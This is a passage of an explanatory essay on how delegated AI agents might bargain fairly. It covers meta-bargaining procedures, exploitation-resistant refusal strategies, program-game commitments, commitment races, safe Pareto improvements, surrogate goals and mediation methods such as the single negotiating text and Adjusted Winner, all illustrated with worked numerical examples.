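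Language models may also differ in which split they treat as normal. In Liang and Xu's supply-contract game, the split depended partly on which company made the model. Alibaba's Qwen3-Max gave up most of the surplus when it sold to other companies' leading models, which looks more like exploitation than deadlock. But Liang and Xu did not ask the models to be fair, so these differences may reflect bargaining habits rather than standards of fairness.

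People sometimes reach deadlock. In Roth and Murnighan's experiment, talks failed unusually often when only the player with the smaller prize knew both prizes and the other player had not been told this. Only the informed player could see that an equal split of the tickets meant unequal winnings. The two players probably had different ideas of an equal split and each mistook the other's demand for greed.

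### Bargaining over the rule

If two agents disagree about which rule to use, they could follow a procedure to settle that question. *A Concessions-Based Mechanism for Meta-Bargaining Problems* (Marco-Gil, Peris and Subiza, 2012) credits the economist Eric van Damme with the first model of bargainers who hold different notions of fairness. *The Nash bargaining solution is optimal* (van Damme, 1986) studies a procedure in which each party names a bargaining solution and demands what that solution would give it. If the demands are incompatible, the parties remove every deal that gives someone more than they demanded. They then apply the same two solutions to the remaining deals, and repeat.

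Suppose Ana's agent names the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution and Ben's names the Nash solution. Ana's agent demands 55.6 for her, and Ben's demands 25 for him. No deal gives both, so the agents remove every deal that gives Ana more than 55.6 or Ben more than 25.

- Nash's solution still selects (50, 25), because that deal remains available and the solution ignores the loss of deals it would not have chosen. Ben's demand stays at 25.
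- The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution depends on each party's best remaining deal. Ben's best has fallen from 40 to 25, but Ana's has fallen further, from 100 to 55.6, so her demand drops to 52.6.

In later rounds, Ana's demand falls to 51.3, then 50.6, and approaches 50, while Ben's stays the same. If both agents had named the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, Ben would have received 22.2, so his agent gains by naming Nash's instead. When Ben's agent names Nash's solution, Ana's agent can't do better than to name it too. Van Damme proved that, of the solutions he allowed, only Nash's is an equilibrium in every bargaining problem.

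That set is quite restrictive. According to a review of *The Nash bargaining solution is optimal*, the parties may name only solutions that are Pareto efficient, symmetric, scale invariant and *risk sensitive*. Risk sensitivity roughly means that a party does not lose when its opponent becomes more risk-averse. Scale invariance rules out the egalitarian solution, so Ben's original agent could not have taken part.

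Excluding the egalitarian solution affects the result. Like Nash's solution, the egalitarian solution stays the same when deals it would not have chosen are removed, so an agent that named it would also refuse to move. In van Damme's procedure, a Kalai–Smorodinsky agent facing it would concede all the way to (33.3, 33.3). Against an agent that insisted on Nash's 50 for Ana, the egalitarian agent would keep demanding 33.3 for Ben, and the procedure would never produce a deal.

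Trockel's *A universal meta bargaining implementation of the Nash solution* (2002) removed the restriction with a different game, in which any number of parties may name any solution and the outcome is still Nash's. Naeve-Steinweg's *A note on van Damme's mechanism* (1999) showed that the original procedure can also produce inefficient deals. For example, if Ana's agent names Nash's solution and Ben's names Kalai and Smorodinsky's, their demands of 50 and 22.2 are low enough to be compatible immediately, and 5.6 hours are wasted. The paper corrected this fault without changing van Damme's conclusion.

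A more serious objection is that other procedures favour other solutions. *Mechanisms supporting the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution* (2003) describes a modified procedure by Youngsub Chun under which only the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution is optimal, and corrects an inefficiency in that procedure. *A non-cooperative approach to meta-bargaining theory* offers another modification under which only the egalitarian solution is always an equilibrium. In *Revising Claims and Resisting Ultimatums in Bargaining Problems*, Spinnewijn and Spinnewyn (2014) show that a single procedure leads to Nash's solution if the parties can never revise their claims, and to the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution if they always can. An agent that understood these results would argue for the procedure that favours its principal, so the agents would disagree about the procedure instead. Van Damme's result is therefore better evidence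 that Nash's solution is hard to undercut than that two agents with different standards would converge on it.

Agents can also build on what both standards grant each side. In *A meta-allocation mechanism in cooperative bargaining*, Anbarci and Yi (1992) analyse a procedure that repeatedly improves the disagreement point until no surplus is left. In a simple version for Ana and Ben's original agents, both standards give Ana at least 33.3 and Ben at least 22.2, so the agents secure those amounts and then apply their standards to the remaining 22.2 hours. Repeating this leads to about (42.2, 28.9), between the two original proposals. But this version rewards extreme claims. If Ana's agent claimed all the remaining hours for her at every stage, she would end up with all 100 hours.

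### Accepting less so that greed doesn't pay

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, looked for a rule that would allow some cooperation without rewarding such claims. In *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation* (2013), he considers two programs that can read each other's code and play four rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma. Each gets 12 if both always cooperate and 8 if neither ever does. One program offers to cooperate only if it may betray the other once, which would give it 14 and the other 9. Yudkowsky argues that the other program should refuse, even though 9 is better than 8, because otherwise every program that reads its code will make the same offer.

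But the opponent may honestly believe that a deal of (11, 13) is fair. Yudkowsky suggests rejecting that deal but accepting a poorer one, such as (10, 11). Both programs get more than 8, but the opponent gets less than the 12 it would have had by accepting the equal deal, so it doesn't benefit from a biased standard. The general rule is to accept an unfair deal only if the other side also does worse than it would under the deal you consider fair. The later post *Cooperative Oracles* formalises and generalises this idea by giving each player a "fair set" of outcomes in which it does not consider itself exploited.

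An agent can get the same effect by rejecting unfair offers at random, often enough that the other side expects to gain less as its offers become more unfair. A comment on the post *a case for fairness enforcing irrational behavior* describes this as the typical method.

Suppose Ben's agent treats Nash's (50, 25) as fair, but Ana's agent demands the Kalai–Smorodinsky deal, (55.6, 22.2). If Ben's agent accepts with probability *p* and a refusal ends the talks, Ana's expected payoff is 55.6*p*, which is less than the 50 she would get from Nash's deal whenever *p* is below 90%. If her agent demanded 80 units instead, her expected payoff would be less than 50 only if *p* were below 62.5%.

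At an acceptance rate of 90%, the parties lose an average of 10 of the 100 hours of surplus. Ben expects 20 units, less than the 22.2 he would get by accepting every time. If Ana's agent can predict this response and is designed only to maximise her payoff, it will ask for 50 from the start, and the parties lose nothing. But if both agents are sincere, neither changes its demand and the loss recurs in every negotiation.

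Letting Ben's agent make the offer doesn't help. Ana's agent regards 22.2 as Ben's fair share, so it would accept an offer of (50, 25) at most 88.9% of the time, which gives average payoffs of (44.4, 22.2).

In the comments on Yudkowsky's post, Stuart Armstrong proposed a less wasteful alternative: each party gets what the other party's standard allows it. Ana would get 50 and Ben 22.2, which leaves 5.6 hours unused. Neither would do worse than under the random refusals, whoever made the offer. (This resembles a safe Pareto improvement, a change to how delegates play that leaves no principal worse off.)

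The weakness of Armstrong's version is that overreaching carries no penalty. Ana gets 50 no matter what her agent claims, so her agent could push Ben's share down out of spite or as a threat. Yudkowsky adds that if even a few agents accept unfair deals, everyone has a reason to demand them in case they meet one of those agents.

The size of the penalty therefore matters. Suppose some of the agents that Ana's agent meets always accept a demand of 55.6, and the rest treat 50 as her fair share. The table shows what proportion would have to always accept 55.6 for Ana to do better by demanding it than by demanding 50.

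| How often the other agents accept 55.6 | Ana's average payoff from them | Demanding 55.6 pays if pushovers exceed |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 50 | 0% |
| 89% | 49.4 | 9% |
| 80% | 44.4 | 50% |

A lower acceptance rate deters more greed, but at 80% two sincere agents lose a fifth of their surplus instead of a tenth.

### What the agents must know

Each remedy depends on a different kind of knowledge.

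| Remedy | What an agent must know about the other side | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Shared convention | That it follows the same rule and uses the same facts | Developers have to agree on the rule |
| Adaptation | Which standard it is following | Stubborn opponents can exploit it |
| Partial refusal | How much it gains from its demand, from the fair deal and from no deal | Sincere disagreements waste surplus |

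A shared convention is the simplest remedy if developers or a platform can agree on one in advance, but choosing it may be hard. *On bargaining norms as solutions to cost–minimization problems* (Tatur, 2024) studies which outcomes a society could most easily sustain as a norm when people can break it at a cost. Depending on technological assumptions, the answer can be the Nash solution, the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution or an equal split of the money.

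Sharing a rule also isn't enough if the agents disagree about the facts. Suppose both use the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, but Ana's agent believes that Ben has work for 80 hours and Ben's agent believes he has work for 100. Ana's agent will demand 55.6 hours and Ben's will demand 50, which together is more than the machine has. Nash's solution would avoid this conflict because it gives each of them 50 hours either way, but it would not help if the agents disagreed about what Ana could get without a deal.

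Adaptation is most useful when no convention exists and the agents will meet repeatedly, because they need time to recognise each other's standards. Stastny and colleagues suggested training agents to deliberate together about which principles to use. Language-model agents can at least state their standards in words. But an agent that wants a larger share can lie about its standard, and the other agent would then be adapting to a bargaining tactic.

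Partial refusal responds only to the demand, so an agent doesn't have to judge whether the other side is sincere. The agent needs fairly accurate estimates of the other side's payoffs, though. If Ana had another machine worth 20 units to her, she would lose less from a refusal, and Ben's agent would have to accept less often than 84% of the time to deter the same demand, assuming it still considered 50 to be her fair share. The unit of Ana's utility doesn't matter, since the calculation uses only ratios of her gains over disagreement.

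The refusals also have to be final and known in advance. If Ana's agent can repeat its demand after each refusal, Ben's agent will soon accept. Once Ana's agent has made the demand, Ben would do better if his agent accepted, so Ana's agent has to believe that Ben won't override the refusal.

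## Can AI agents make commitments that prevent threats and failed bargains?

Ben's agent can deter greedy demands only if Ana's agent believes its refusals are final. People struggle to prove that their own refusals are final. A buyer who swears $65 is their limit can pay $70 a minute later, so Schelling's negotiators relied on side bets and on boards that couldn't meet.

Software may make more convincing commitments than people do, because anyone who can read a program's code can see in advance how it will respond to an offer. Nobody can read a language model this way, since its behaviour depends on billions of numbers. But a designer can put a few lines of ordinary code between the model and the outside world, for example to block any payment above $65. A seller then only has to check those lines and confirm that they are the ones running, which some chips can certify.

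The commitment binds the buyer only if something stops them from starting a new program, such as a deadline or money in an account that only the old program controls.

### Programs that read each other

In a *program game*, each player submits a program that can read the other players' programs before acting. *Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) applies this idea to a Prisoner's Dilemma in which two programmers each decide whether to open their disk space to public use. Suppose each gets 3 if both share and 1 if neither does. If only one shares, the sharer gets 0 and the other gets 4. Without such programs, each does better by not sharing, whatever the other does, so they end up with 1 each.

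Suppose both programmers submit this program: "If the other program's text is identical to mine, share. Otherwise, don't." The texts match, so both programs share and each programmer gets 3. A programmer who submits anything else faces a program that doesn't share, and so gets at most 1. Neither can gain by switching, so sharing is an equilibrium even though they play only once.

With exact matching, a single extra blank line would prevent cooperation. A more tolerant program shares 1% of the time without running a simulation. Otherwise, it simulates how the other program would respond to it and copies that response. When two such programs meet, each simulation may start another, but eventually one program shares without running a simulation, and all the others copy it. Against a program that never shares, the tolerant program shares only 1% of the time.

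In any two-player game, each player has a minimum payoff, the lowest the other player can hold them to however well they respond. Kalai, Kalai and colleagues (2010) proved in *A commitment folk theorem* that for every finite two-player game, there is a set of conditional commitment devices with which the players can reach, in equilibrium, any feasible payoffs that give both at least their minimum. The commitments are voluntary, since each player can still play the original game without one.

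Commitment devices have to be well defined. Kalai and colleagues imagine two shops that each advertise a price of $500 and promise to undercut any competitor by $50. No pair of prices fits both advertisements. Their devices avoid this circularity by responding to the other side's device (here, the text of its advertisement) rather than to the resulting price.

Some agreements also need a lottery that neither side can rig. For example, two players can each seal the number 1 or 2 in an envelope, and the first gets the item if the numbers match. A player who picks at random has an even chance of getting it, whatever the other picks. In one of Kalai and colleagues' games, programs that randomise separately can give both players at most 3.125, while a joint lottery gives both 5.

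For Ana and Ben, the minimum is what each gets without a deal, which is zero. Every division of the laser cutter's hours is therefore an equilibrium, from 100 hours for Ana to 80 for Ben. In each equilibrium, both programs in effect accept only that division. Readable commitments can remove the reason to cheat on a deal, but they don't determine which deal to make. Kalai and colleagues compare the situation to an estate agent's office full of contracts, where a sale takes effect only if the buyer and seller sign the same one. They expect the parties to choose the same contract if they can talk first, but for Ana and Ben that conversation would be the original negotiation over how to divide the hours.

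Conditional commitments can also hurt outsiders. If every furniture shop promises to match its competitors' prices, no shop can win customers with a lower price, so all of them can charge what a monopolist would.

### Disclosing limits on condition

The theorem assumes that the players know each other's payoffs. *A folk theorem for Bayesian games with commitment* (2013) extends it to players with private information, but the outcomes they can reach must still be incentive compatible. Conditional commitments alone therefore don't remove the limit that Myerson and Satterthwaite proved.

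*Commitment games with conditional information revelation* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) adds programs that can disclose private information on condition that the other side does too. In the desk example, a seller who proves that their limit is $60 may get an offer of $61, so they have a reason to withhold the proof. Suppose instead that each party submits a program that discloses proof of its limit only to a program that will do the same. If both disclose and a sale is worthwhile, they trade at the midpoint of the two limits. Otherwise they don't trade. With limits of $60 and $80, they trade at $70, a sale that the split-the-difference auction would have lost. Neither party can exaggerate, because each limit comes with proof, and a party that withholds its proof gets nothing.

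Earlier research found that players often reveal their information even without such conditions. But DiGiovanni and Clifton give examples in which full efficiency is possible with conditional disclosure but not with ordinary disclosure.

Like ordinary disclosure, the method needs proof of the principals' true limits, which readable code alone doesn't provide. If no deal is possible, each side has also revealed its limit without gaining anything. Running the programs in a sealed environment that reports only a price or "no deal" could prevent this. The parties still have to agree on a rule for setting the price, such as the midpoint.

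### A third party that makes the moves

Agents that can't read each other's code might still trust a third party. Monderer and Tennenholtz (2006) study a mediator that plays on behalf of anyone who lets it. It follows a rule that everyone knows in advance, and it cannot force anyone to take part.

In the disk-space game, the mediator could share on behalf of both programmers if both sign up, and refuse to share on behalf of a programmer who signs up alone. If the other programmer has signed up, joining gives you 3 and staying out gives you at most 1. If the other has stayed out, the mediator makes the move you would have wanted. Signing up is therefore never worse than playing directly. Monderer and Tennenholtz focus on a more demanding version for many players, *strong mediated equilibrium*, in which no group can gain by leaving together. They show that mediators make this possible in a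 rich class of settings.

*Mediated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Ivanov, Zisman and Chernyshev, 2023) describes a mediator trained alongside learning agents instead of one with a handwritten rule. The mediator learned to maximise the group's total payoff, under constraints that encouraged agents to cooperate through it.

A mediator makes verification easier, because everyone checks one program instead of each other's. But someone still has to choose the mediator's rule. For the laser cutter, "50 hours each if both sign up" would work, and so would "80 hours for Ana and 20 for Ben".

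### Racing to commit

Readable code also makes it easier to use Schelling's tactic of binding oneself first. If Ana's agent irrevocably commits to demanding 80 hours and shows Ben's agent the code, Ben's agent can get only 20 hours or nothing. Each agent therefore has an incentive to commit first, and if checking the other's code takes a minute, both may commit to demanding 80 hours before either sees the other's commitment.

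Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, argues that consequentialist agents can get caught in races to commit first, sometimes with disastrous results. By "consequentialist" he means that an agent compares the options now open to it, without caring whether someone's malicious behaviour created them. Such an agent gives in to whoever commits first, which makes it a tempting target. Committing early is dangerous because the agent knows little about the other side and has had little time to think. Kokotajlo introduced his claims as "vaguely stated and weakly held", but later added that they had stood the test of time.

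One reply is that a capable agent would reject unfair demands no matter how early the other side committed to them, so rushing to commit would gain nothing. But this refusal is itself a commitment, and it deters the other agent only if that agent knows about it before making its own. It can also lead to deadlock if the agents disagree about what is fair.

*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) suggested that an agent could avoid pressure by not simulating the other side until it has made its own commitment. Its author withdrew that claim in April 2025 after finding a "potentially fatal flaw". The more modest hope that remains is that the proposed solution could stop a small overlap between two sides' commitments from escalating into disaster.

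### Should threats affect the division?

Agents could avoid a race by agreeing on a rule for dividing the gains, but some rules reward threats. One is the *coco value* (short for "cooperative–competitive"), which applies when the parties can pay each other. With two parties, each starts with half of the largest total they can achieve together. This split is then adjusted using a hypothetical contest in which each tries to maximise its own payoff minus the other's. Whoever would fall behind pays half the difference to the other. *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions??* describes the version for larger groups, in which coalitions compete in the same way.

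Suppose Ana and Ben's deal is worth $100 in total, and they can make the same threats as before, a price war and a lawsuit, with the losses now in dollars. In the contest, both make their threats, and Ana loses $40 while Ben loses $25, which puts her $15 behind. The coco value gives her $42.50 and Ben $57.50. If Ana could destroy another $20 of Ben's money at no cost to herself, her share would rise by $10, so the rule gives her a reason to look for more damaging threats.

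A later post on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research, proposed the *ROSE value* to remove this incentive. One of the post's theorems shows that giving players buttons that destroy each other's payoffs does not change what anyone gets.

Threats are hard to separate from ordinary bargaining, though. One commenter imagined a baker who has already baked a loaf and can either give it to Alice or throw it away. Throwing it away would only hurt Alice, so under the ROSE value she pays only one cent. The baker can avoid this by agreeing on a price before baking, when refusing to bake would save the cost of the ingredients. But many sellers have already made what they sell. The ROSE value can also allow several divisions where the coco value gives only one, so two agents that both used the ROSE value might still have to bargain.

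Either rule works only if both sides adopt it. Under the coco value, Ben's lawsuit brings him $7.50 more than an even split would, so he has little reason to accept a rule that ignores threats.

### Safe Pareto improvements

A different approach, the *safe Pareto improvement*, makes failure less destructive without changing either side's bargaining position. No principal ends up worse off than in the original game, however the delegates would have played it.

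*Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) illustrates the idea with two countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia, that both want a desert with newly discovered oil. Each leaves the decision to a representative whose strategic skill it trusts. A representative can demand the desert or hold back, with or without an army. An armed country can invade an unarmed one, so each representative is better off armed whatever the other does. With both armed, there are four possible outcomes. Suppose the payoffs are as follows, with Aliceland's first.

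| | Bobbesia demands | Bobbesia holds back |
|---|---|---|
| Aliceland demands | −5, −5 (war) | 2, 0 |
| Aliceland holds back | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

The countries can't predict which outcome their representatives will reach. They might sign a treaty to share the desert, but a country that expects the other to back down would rather have 2 than 1. The safe improvement works like this:

1. Each country tells its representative to leave the army at home, provided that the other country gives the same instructions.
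2. Without armies, two competing demands lead to a shared desert instead of a war, so each country really gets 1.
3. Each country also tells its representative to treat two competing demands as if they were worth −5.
4. The representatives now face the same numbers as in the table, so they should make the same choices as before.

If the two countries would have gone to war, each gets 1 instead of −5, and any other outcome stays the same. Neither country has to predict anything or give up the chance of getting the whole desert.

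Without the third step, the representatives would know that a clash was harmless, and both would demand the desert every time. A country whose rival would otherwise have backed down would then get 1 instead of 2.

The argument assumes that representatives never choose an option that is worse than another no matter what the other side does, and that they play games with the same structure in the same way. The second assumption seems reasonable for software that decides from payoffs alone. It is less safe for a language model, which may respond differently to the word "army" than to the word "leader".

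### Surrogate goals

A *surrogate goal* uses the same method against threats. Suppose Ana threatens Ben with the price war that would cost him 20 units and her 10. Ben can tell his agent to act as if deleting a particular worthless file would also cost him 20 units. Ana can then threaten to delete the file instead, and Ben's agent will respond exactly as it would to the threat of a price war. If the agent gives in, Ana gets what she would have got anyway. If it refuses and she carries out the threat, Ben loses only the file instead of 20 units.

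Deleting a file costs Ana almost nothing, so a threat to delete it is more believable than a threat to start a price war. She may therefore make the threat more often, which would leave Ben worse off than before. To prevent this, Ben could choose a surrogate that costs Ana nearly 10 units to harm. His agent must also give in to surrogate threats no more readily than to real ones, and it shouldn't spend his money protecting the file.

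Ana will threaten the price war unless she believes that Ben's agent really cares about the file. Convincing the other side is the main practical obstacle both to surrogate goals and to the countries' instructions. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) points out that proving a representative follows an altered set of goals requires a close look at how it makes decisions. That may be possible for some software, but it seems infeasible when people make the decisions in their heads.

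### Improvements that outsiders can check

*Promises Made, Promises Kept* looks for promises that outsiders can check afterwards from what the parties did, so that a court or damage to a party's reputation can enforce them. In its example, two countries dispute a seaway that melting ice has newly opened between them. Each can claim the disputed part with its navy or by diplomatic announcement.

| Country 1, Country 2 | Original payoffs | Payoffs in the token game |
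|---|---|---|
| Announcement, announcement | 2, 2 | 3.2, 3.2 |
| Navy, announcement | 5, 0 | 5, 2 |
| Announcement, navy | 0, 5 | 2, 5 |
| Navy, navy | −10, −10 | −4, −4 |

In the *token game*, each country writes "navy" or "announcement" on a piece of paper, and they reveal the papers together. The words have no effect by themselves, but the countries have committed to take particular real actions for each pair of words, sometimes after a lottery. Each payoff *v* becomes 0.6*v* + 2, so the game keeps its structure and nobody does worse. (Sauerberg and Oesterheld print −5.5 in the last row, but their formula gives −4, which the countries can achieve with an even chance of joint control or war.)

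The extra gains come from options that the countries would never choose on their own. If both claim the full seaway, one with its navy and the other by announcement, they get 8 and −1, for a total of 7, which is more than the total for any outcome in the original column. Each country would normally avoid such a claim because it always does better by claiming only the disputed part. If a lottery gives Country 1 the 8 two thirds of the time and Country 2 the 8 otherwise, their average payoffs are 5 and 2. This arrangement requires checking only whether the countries acted as promised, not what their goals are.

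In *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026) let the parties make payments as well. Their most unusual scheme involves an outside bettor. In a version of Chicken, two drivers head towards each other and each chooses to dare or swerve. If both dare, they crash and lose 9 each. If only one dares, that driver gets 5 and the other gets 1. If both swerve, they get 3 each. The payoffs add up to 6 in every outcome except the crash.

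The drivers can agree to choose by token and never actually crash. If both tokens read "dare", they swerve but pay out a total of 24, so that each still ends up with −9. The payment goes to whoever holds a security that the drivers sold beforehand. A bettor who expects each driver to choose "dare" one time in six would value the security at 24/36, or about 0.67. The drivers split that price and are better off whatever they choose.

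The bettor gains only if the drivers clash, and so has a reason to provoke them. The scheme assumes that the bettor can't influence play, that the drivers make no other commitments before the sale, and that the price doesn't change what they expect of each other. The drivers must also be able to pay a sum that would hurt as much as a crash.

To see how often such improvements exist, Sauerberg and Oesterheld generated 50,000 random two-player games for each size from 3 to 9 options per player. Token games with payments produced safe improvements much more often than earlier methods, and the improvements were larger. However, payments tended to make it harder to choose among the improvements, because the players can divide the extra gains in many ways. Random games may not resemble real disputes, so the test is better for comparing methods than for estimating how often any of them would help.

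The same reasoning can help someone who sets the rules for others. *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025) studies when a designer can conclude that one game will turn out better than another without predicting how people will play them. A negotiation platform could use such comparisons to choose between sets of rules.

### Would both sides agree to the same improvement?

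In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024) ask whether self-interested principals would adopt safe improvements and whether they could agree on one. In their main example, two AI assistants choose a meeting time. Slot 1 is worth 3 to the first principal and 1 to the second, slot 2 is worth 1 and 3, and slot 3 is worth 1 to each. If the assistants choose different slots, neither principal gets anything.

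Bargaining can still fail when the programs can read each other's code. If each principal thinks the other's program will probably give way to a stubborn one, both will submit stubborn programs. The programs can read each other only after they are submitted, when the principals can no longer change them.

DiGiovanni and colleagues add programs that renegotiate. Such a program checks whether the other program renegotiates too. If so, it works out what their default programs would do. If the result is wasteful and both programs name the same improvement, they take it. Otherwise, they follow their defaults. In the example, both could name slot 3, which would give each side 1 instead of 0.

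DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that each principal expects to do at least as well with a renegotiating program as without one, provided it is certain that the other side won't punish it for using one. They find such punishment implausible because renegotiation doesn't harm a program that declines it. Their result addresses the concern a principal might have that willingness to renegotiate looks weak.

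But the comparison holds the default programs fixed, and principals may write tougher defaults once failure does less harm. In the meeting example, a principal gets 1 either by giving way or by clashing and renegotiating to slot 3, so insisting on one's favourite slot no longer carries any risk. If both always insist, they will always meet in slot 3, although slots 1 and 2 each have twice the total value. The countries in Oesterheld and Conitzer's example avoid this by making their representatives treat a harmless clash as if it did harm.

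The principals also have to name the same improvement, which Oesterheld and Conitzer call the *SPI selection problem*. In DiGiovanni and colleagues' partial solution, each program lists all the improvements it would accept, and the list can depend on the other side's program. If the lists overlap, a rule fixed in advance picks a shared option that no other shared option improves on for both sides.

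They prove that each party can then expect at least the lowest payoff it would get in any Pareto efficient outcome. If talks would otherwise leave both parties below that level, a party can add options to its list that raise the other side exactly to its minimum. Because these options don't favour the other side, they give it no reason to remove the options the first party likes best. Adding the new options has no downside and may prevent a failure, so both parties have a reason to do it.

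This result also assumes that the parties know the game's payoffs, read each other's code exactly, recognise programs of the right type, and are certain that nobody will punish the added options. It further assumes that an indifferent principal chooses the longer list. DiGiovanni and colleagues describe their setting as idealised. They also show that the guarantee can't be any higher in general.

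The guarantee helps more when failure would be worse. If Ana and Ben's talks collapsed and both carried out their threats, Ana would end up with −40 and Ben with −25. Every efficient way to share the laser cutter gives Ana at least 20, because Ben can't use more than 80 hours, and gives Ben at least 0. The guarantee would therefore prevent the price war and the lawsuit. For the desk, however, each side's worst efficient price gives them a gain of zero, the same as no sale, so two stubborn agents could satisfy the guarantee and still lose the $40.

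## How should a mediation tool find and propose an agreement?

A mediator can't impose terms on the buyer and seller of the desk, but it can use what each tells it in confidence and propose a deal that neither wants to propose first. It may also notice a trade that both have missed. Hidden information still limits what it can achieve, as it does for every procedure.

### Keeping a weakness secret

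Hörner, Morelli and Squintani (2015), in *Mediation and Peace*, compare a mediator with an arbitrator who can enforce a settlement. In their model, two countries dispute something valuable that a war would partly destroy, and each knows only its own strength.

Suppose two countries both claim an oil field worth $100 million, and a war would destroy $20 million of that. Two equally strong countries would each expect $40 million from a war. A strong country fighting a weak one would expect $70 million and leave the weak one $10 million. Each country has a 60% chance of being strong. A strong country that doesn't know whether its opponent is strong then expects $52 million from war, so it rejects an even split, which would give it $50 million.

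Giving strong countries more would tempt weak ones to claim strength. To deter such bluffs, the talks must sometimes fail when both countries say they are strong. The best arbitrator hears each country in private and then follows this rule:

- If both are weak, they split the field evenly.
- If only one is strong, it gets $63.3 million.
- If both are strong, they split the field evenly 44% of the time, and otherwise the arbitrator lets them fight.

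A mediator can't copy this rule, because a strong country that is offered $63.3 million can infer that its opponent is weak. It would then rather fight, since war against a weak opponent is worth $70 million. So when only one country is strong, the mediator offers it $70 million two thirds of the time and an even split one third of the time, which still averages $63.3 million. A strong country that is offered the even split knows only that there is a one in three chance its opponent is weak, so war is worth ⅓ × 70 + ⅔ × 40 = $50 million, no more than the offer.

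| Procedure | Chance of war |
|---|---|
| No information exchanged | 60% |
| Open talks in which both countries are honest | 30% |
| Mediator with private meetings | 20% |
| Arbitrator who can enforce terms | 20% |

Hörner and colleagues prove that the best mediator in their model always prevents exactly as many wars as the best arbitrator, which is why the last two rows are equal. Open talks do worse here because a strong country always learns when its opponent is weak and then insists on $70 million. This makes bluffing more tempting, so talks between two countries that both claim to be strong have to fail five times in six to deter it.

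Filtering information helps in this model when war would be very costly, or when strong opponents are neither too common nor too rare. Otherwise, open talks can do as well. The benefit also depends on what the parties are hiding. Hörner and colleagues report that Fey and Ramsay found no advantage for private meetings when each side hid its cost of war instead of its chance of winning. The desk sale is closer to that case, because the buyer's limit doesn't change what the seller gets if the sale fails.

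The mediator must also be willing to quit. When it quits in the example, both countries can infer that the other is strong. Both would gain from an even split, but the model assumes that they fight. If the mediator couldn't resist trying again, bluffing would be less risky for weak countries. Hörner and colleagues say that mediation might then be no better than direct talks.

### One draft that everyone criticises

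A party that makes an offer reveals something about what it would accept. If the seller suggests $80 for the desk, the buyer will probably treat $80 as the new maximum. The *single-text procedure* avoids this by having the mediator write the proposals. Simmons, in *A History of Roger Fisher's Single Negotiating Text*, credits the method to Fisher, a Harvard law professor.

The mediator asks both sides about their interests and writes a rough draft. Each side only says what is wrong with the draft and doesn't have to accept it or make a counteroffer. For example, a buyer can complain that four weeks is too long to wait for a desk without offering to pay more for faster delivery. The mediator then revises the draft and asks again. When the mediator can't improve it further, each side answers yes or no to the whole text.

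The best-known use of the method was at Camp David in September 1978, when US President Jimmy Carter brought together Anwar Sadat of Egypt and Menachem Begin of Israel. According to The Cairo Review's *Lessons from the Thirteen Days in September* (2019), Carter expected to act as a facilitator who would help the two men understand each other, but their first meeting was so hostile that he had to separate them. He then worked out proposals with one leader at a time while his staff met the two delegations separately, according to DocsTeach, a teaching site of the US National Archives.

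The *Editorial Note* on the summit from the US State Department's Office of the Historian describes how a team of American experts followed each side's changing position and wrote wording to bridge the gaps. The talks produced two "framework" documents, one for peace in the Middle East and one for a treaty between Egypt and Israel. Annotated drafts of both survive, but no minutes exist for many of Carter's meetings with the delegations, so historians rely heavily on the participants' memoirs.

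*Roger Fisher* (2013), a tribute in the *Harvard Law Review*, says that Fisher's advice helped the negotiations. It is hard to tell how much the procedure itself contributed. Carter described himself as a "mediator and active negotiator", and he led a superpower that both countries wanted on their side. Software using the same drafting method would have none of that influence.

Control of the draft is also a form of power. This is easy to see in the *improving direction method*, an algorithm that computer scientists developed from the single text. As *An Improved Two-Party Negotiation Over Continues Issues Method Secure Against Manipulatory Behavior* (2012) describes it, the mediator asks each party which way it would like to change the current draft. The mediator then picks a direction that helps both parties and moves the draft that way until going further would start to hurt one of them.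 It repeats this until no direction helps both.

If the first draft of the desk deal is delivery in four weeks at $80, the method can find faster delivery at a higher price. But suppose the first draft is delivery this week at $75, which gives the seller $5 and the buyer $55. No change would make both of them better off, so the method stops at once. The method can find improvements that benefit both sides, but the first draft largely determines how the gains are divided.

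### Improving a deal after signing it

In a column called *Post-settlement settlements*, Howard Raiffa, a Harvard decision analyst, suggested looking for better terms after the parties have agreed. *Congratulations, You Reached Agreement. Now Can You Make It Better?* explains that the parties ask each other whether any change would make the agreement better for both. If they find one, they adopt it, and otherwise the signed deal stands.

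Suppose the buyer and seller have signed a contract for delivery in four weeks at $80. If each tells a mediator in confidence how much the delivery date matters to them, the mediator can propose delivery this week at $100, which would raise each one's gain from $20 to $30.

The signed deal has become the disagreement point, so neither party can end up with less than $20. This makes revealing priorities safer than it was before signing, but some risk remains because the parties still have to divide the extra $20, and each would get more of it by understating how much the change helps. Parties who expect a second round might also hold back good trades in the first one.

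Software could make this step routine. A lawyer's time costs too much to spend on finding a better delivery date for a desk, but a program could search thousands of small contracts for possible improvements like this.

### Dividing issues by points

For disputes over several issues, a tool can calculate a proposal directly. In *Adjusted Winner*, a procedure by the political scientist Steven Brams and the mathematician Alan Taylor, each of two parties divides 100 points among the issues. Suppose Ana and Ben are closing a business they own together.

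| | Ana's points | Ben's points | Ana's ÷ Ben's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workshop | 60 | 30 | 2 |
| Stock of materials | 25 | 20 | 1.25 |
| Laser cutter | 15 | 50 | 0.3 |

1. Each item goes to whoever gave it more points. Ana gets the workshop and the stock, worth 85 points to her, and Ben gets the laser cutter, worth 50 to him.
2. Ana is ahead, so she has to give something up. She starts with the item that has the lowest ratio among those she won, because it costs her the least for each point Ben gains. That is the stock.
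3. If a fraction *x* of the stock moves to Ben, Ana has 85 − 25*x* and Ben has 50 + 20*x*. These are equal when *x* = 35/45, or about 78%. Each then has about 65.6 points.

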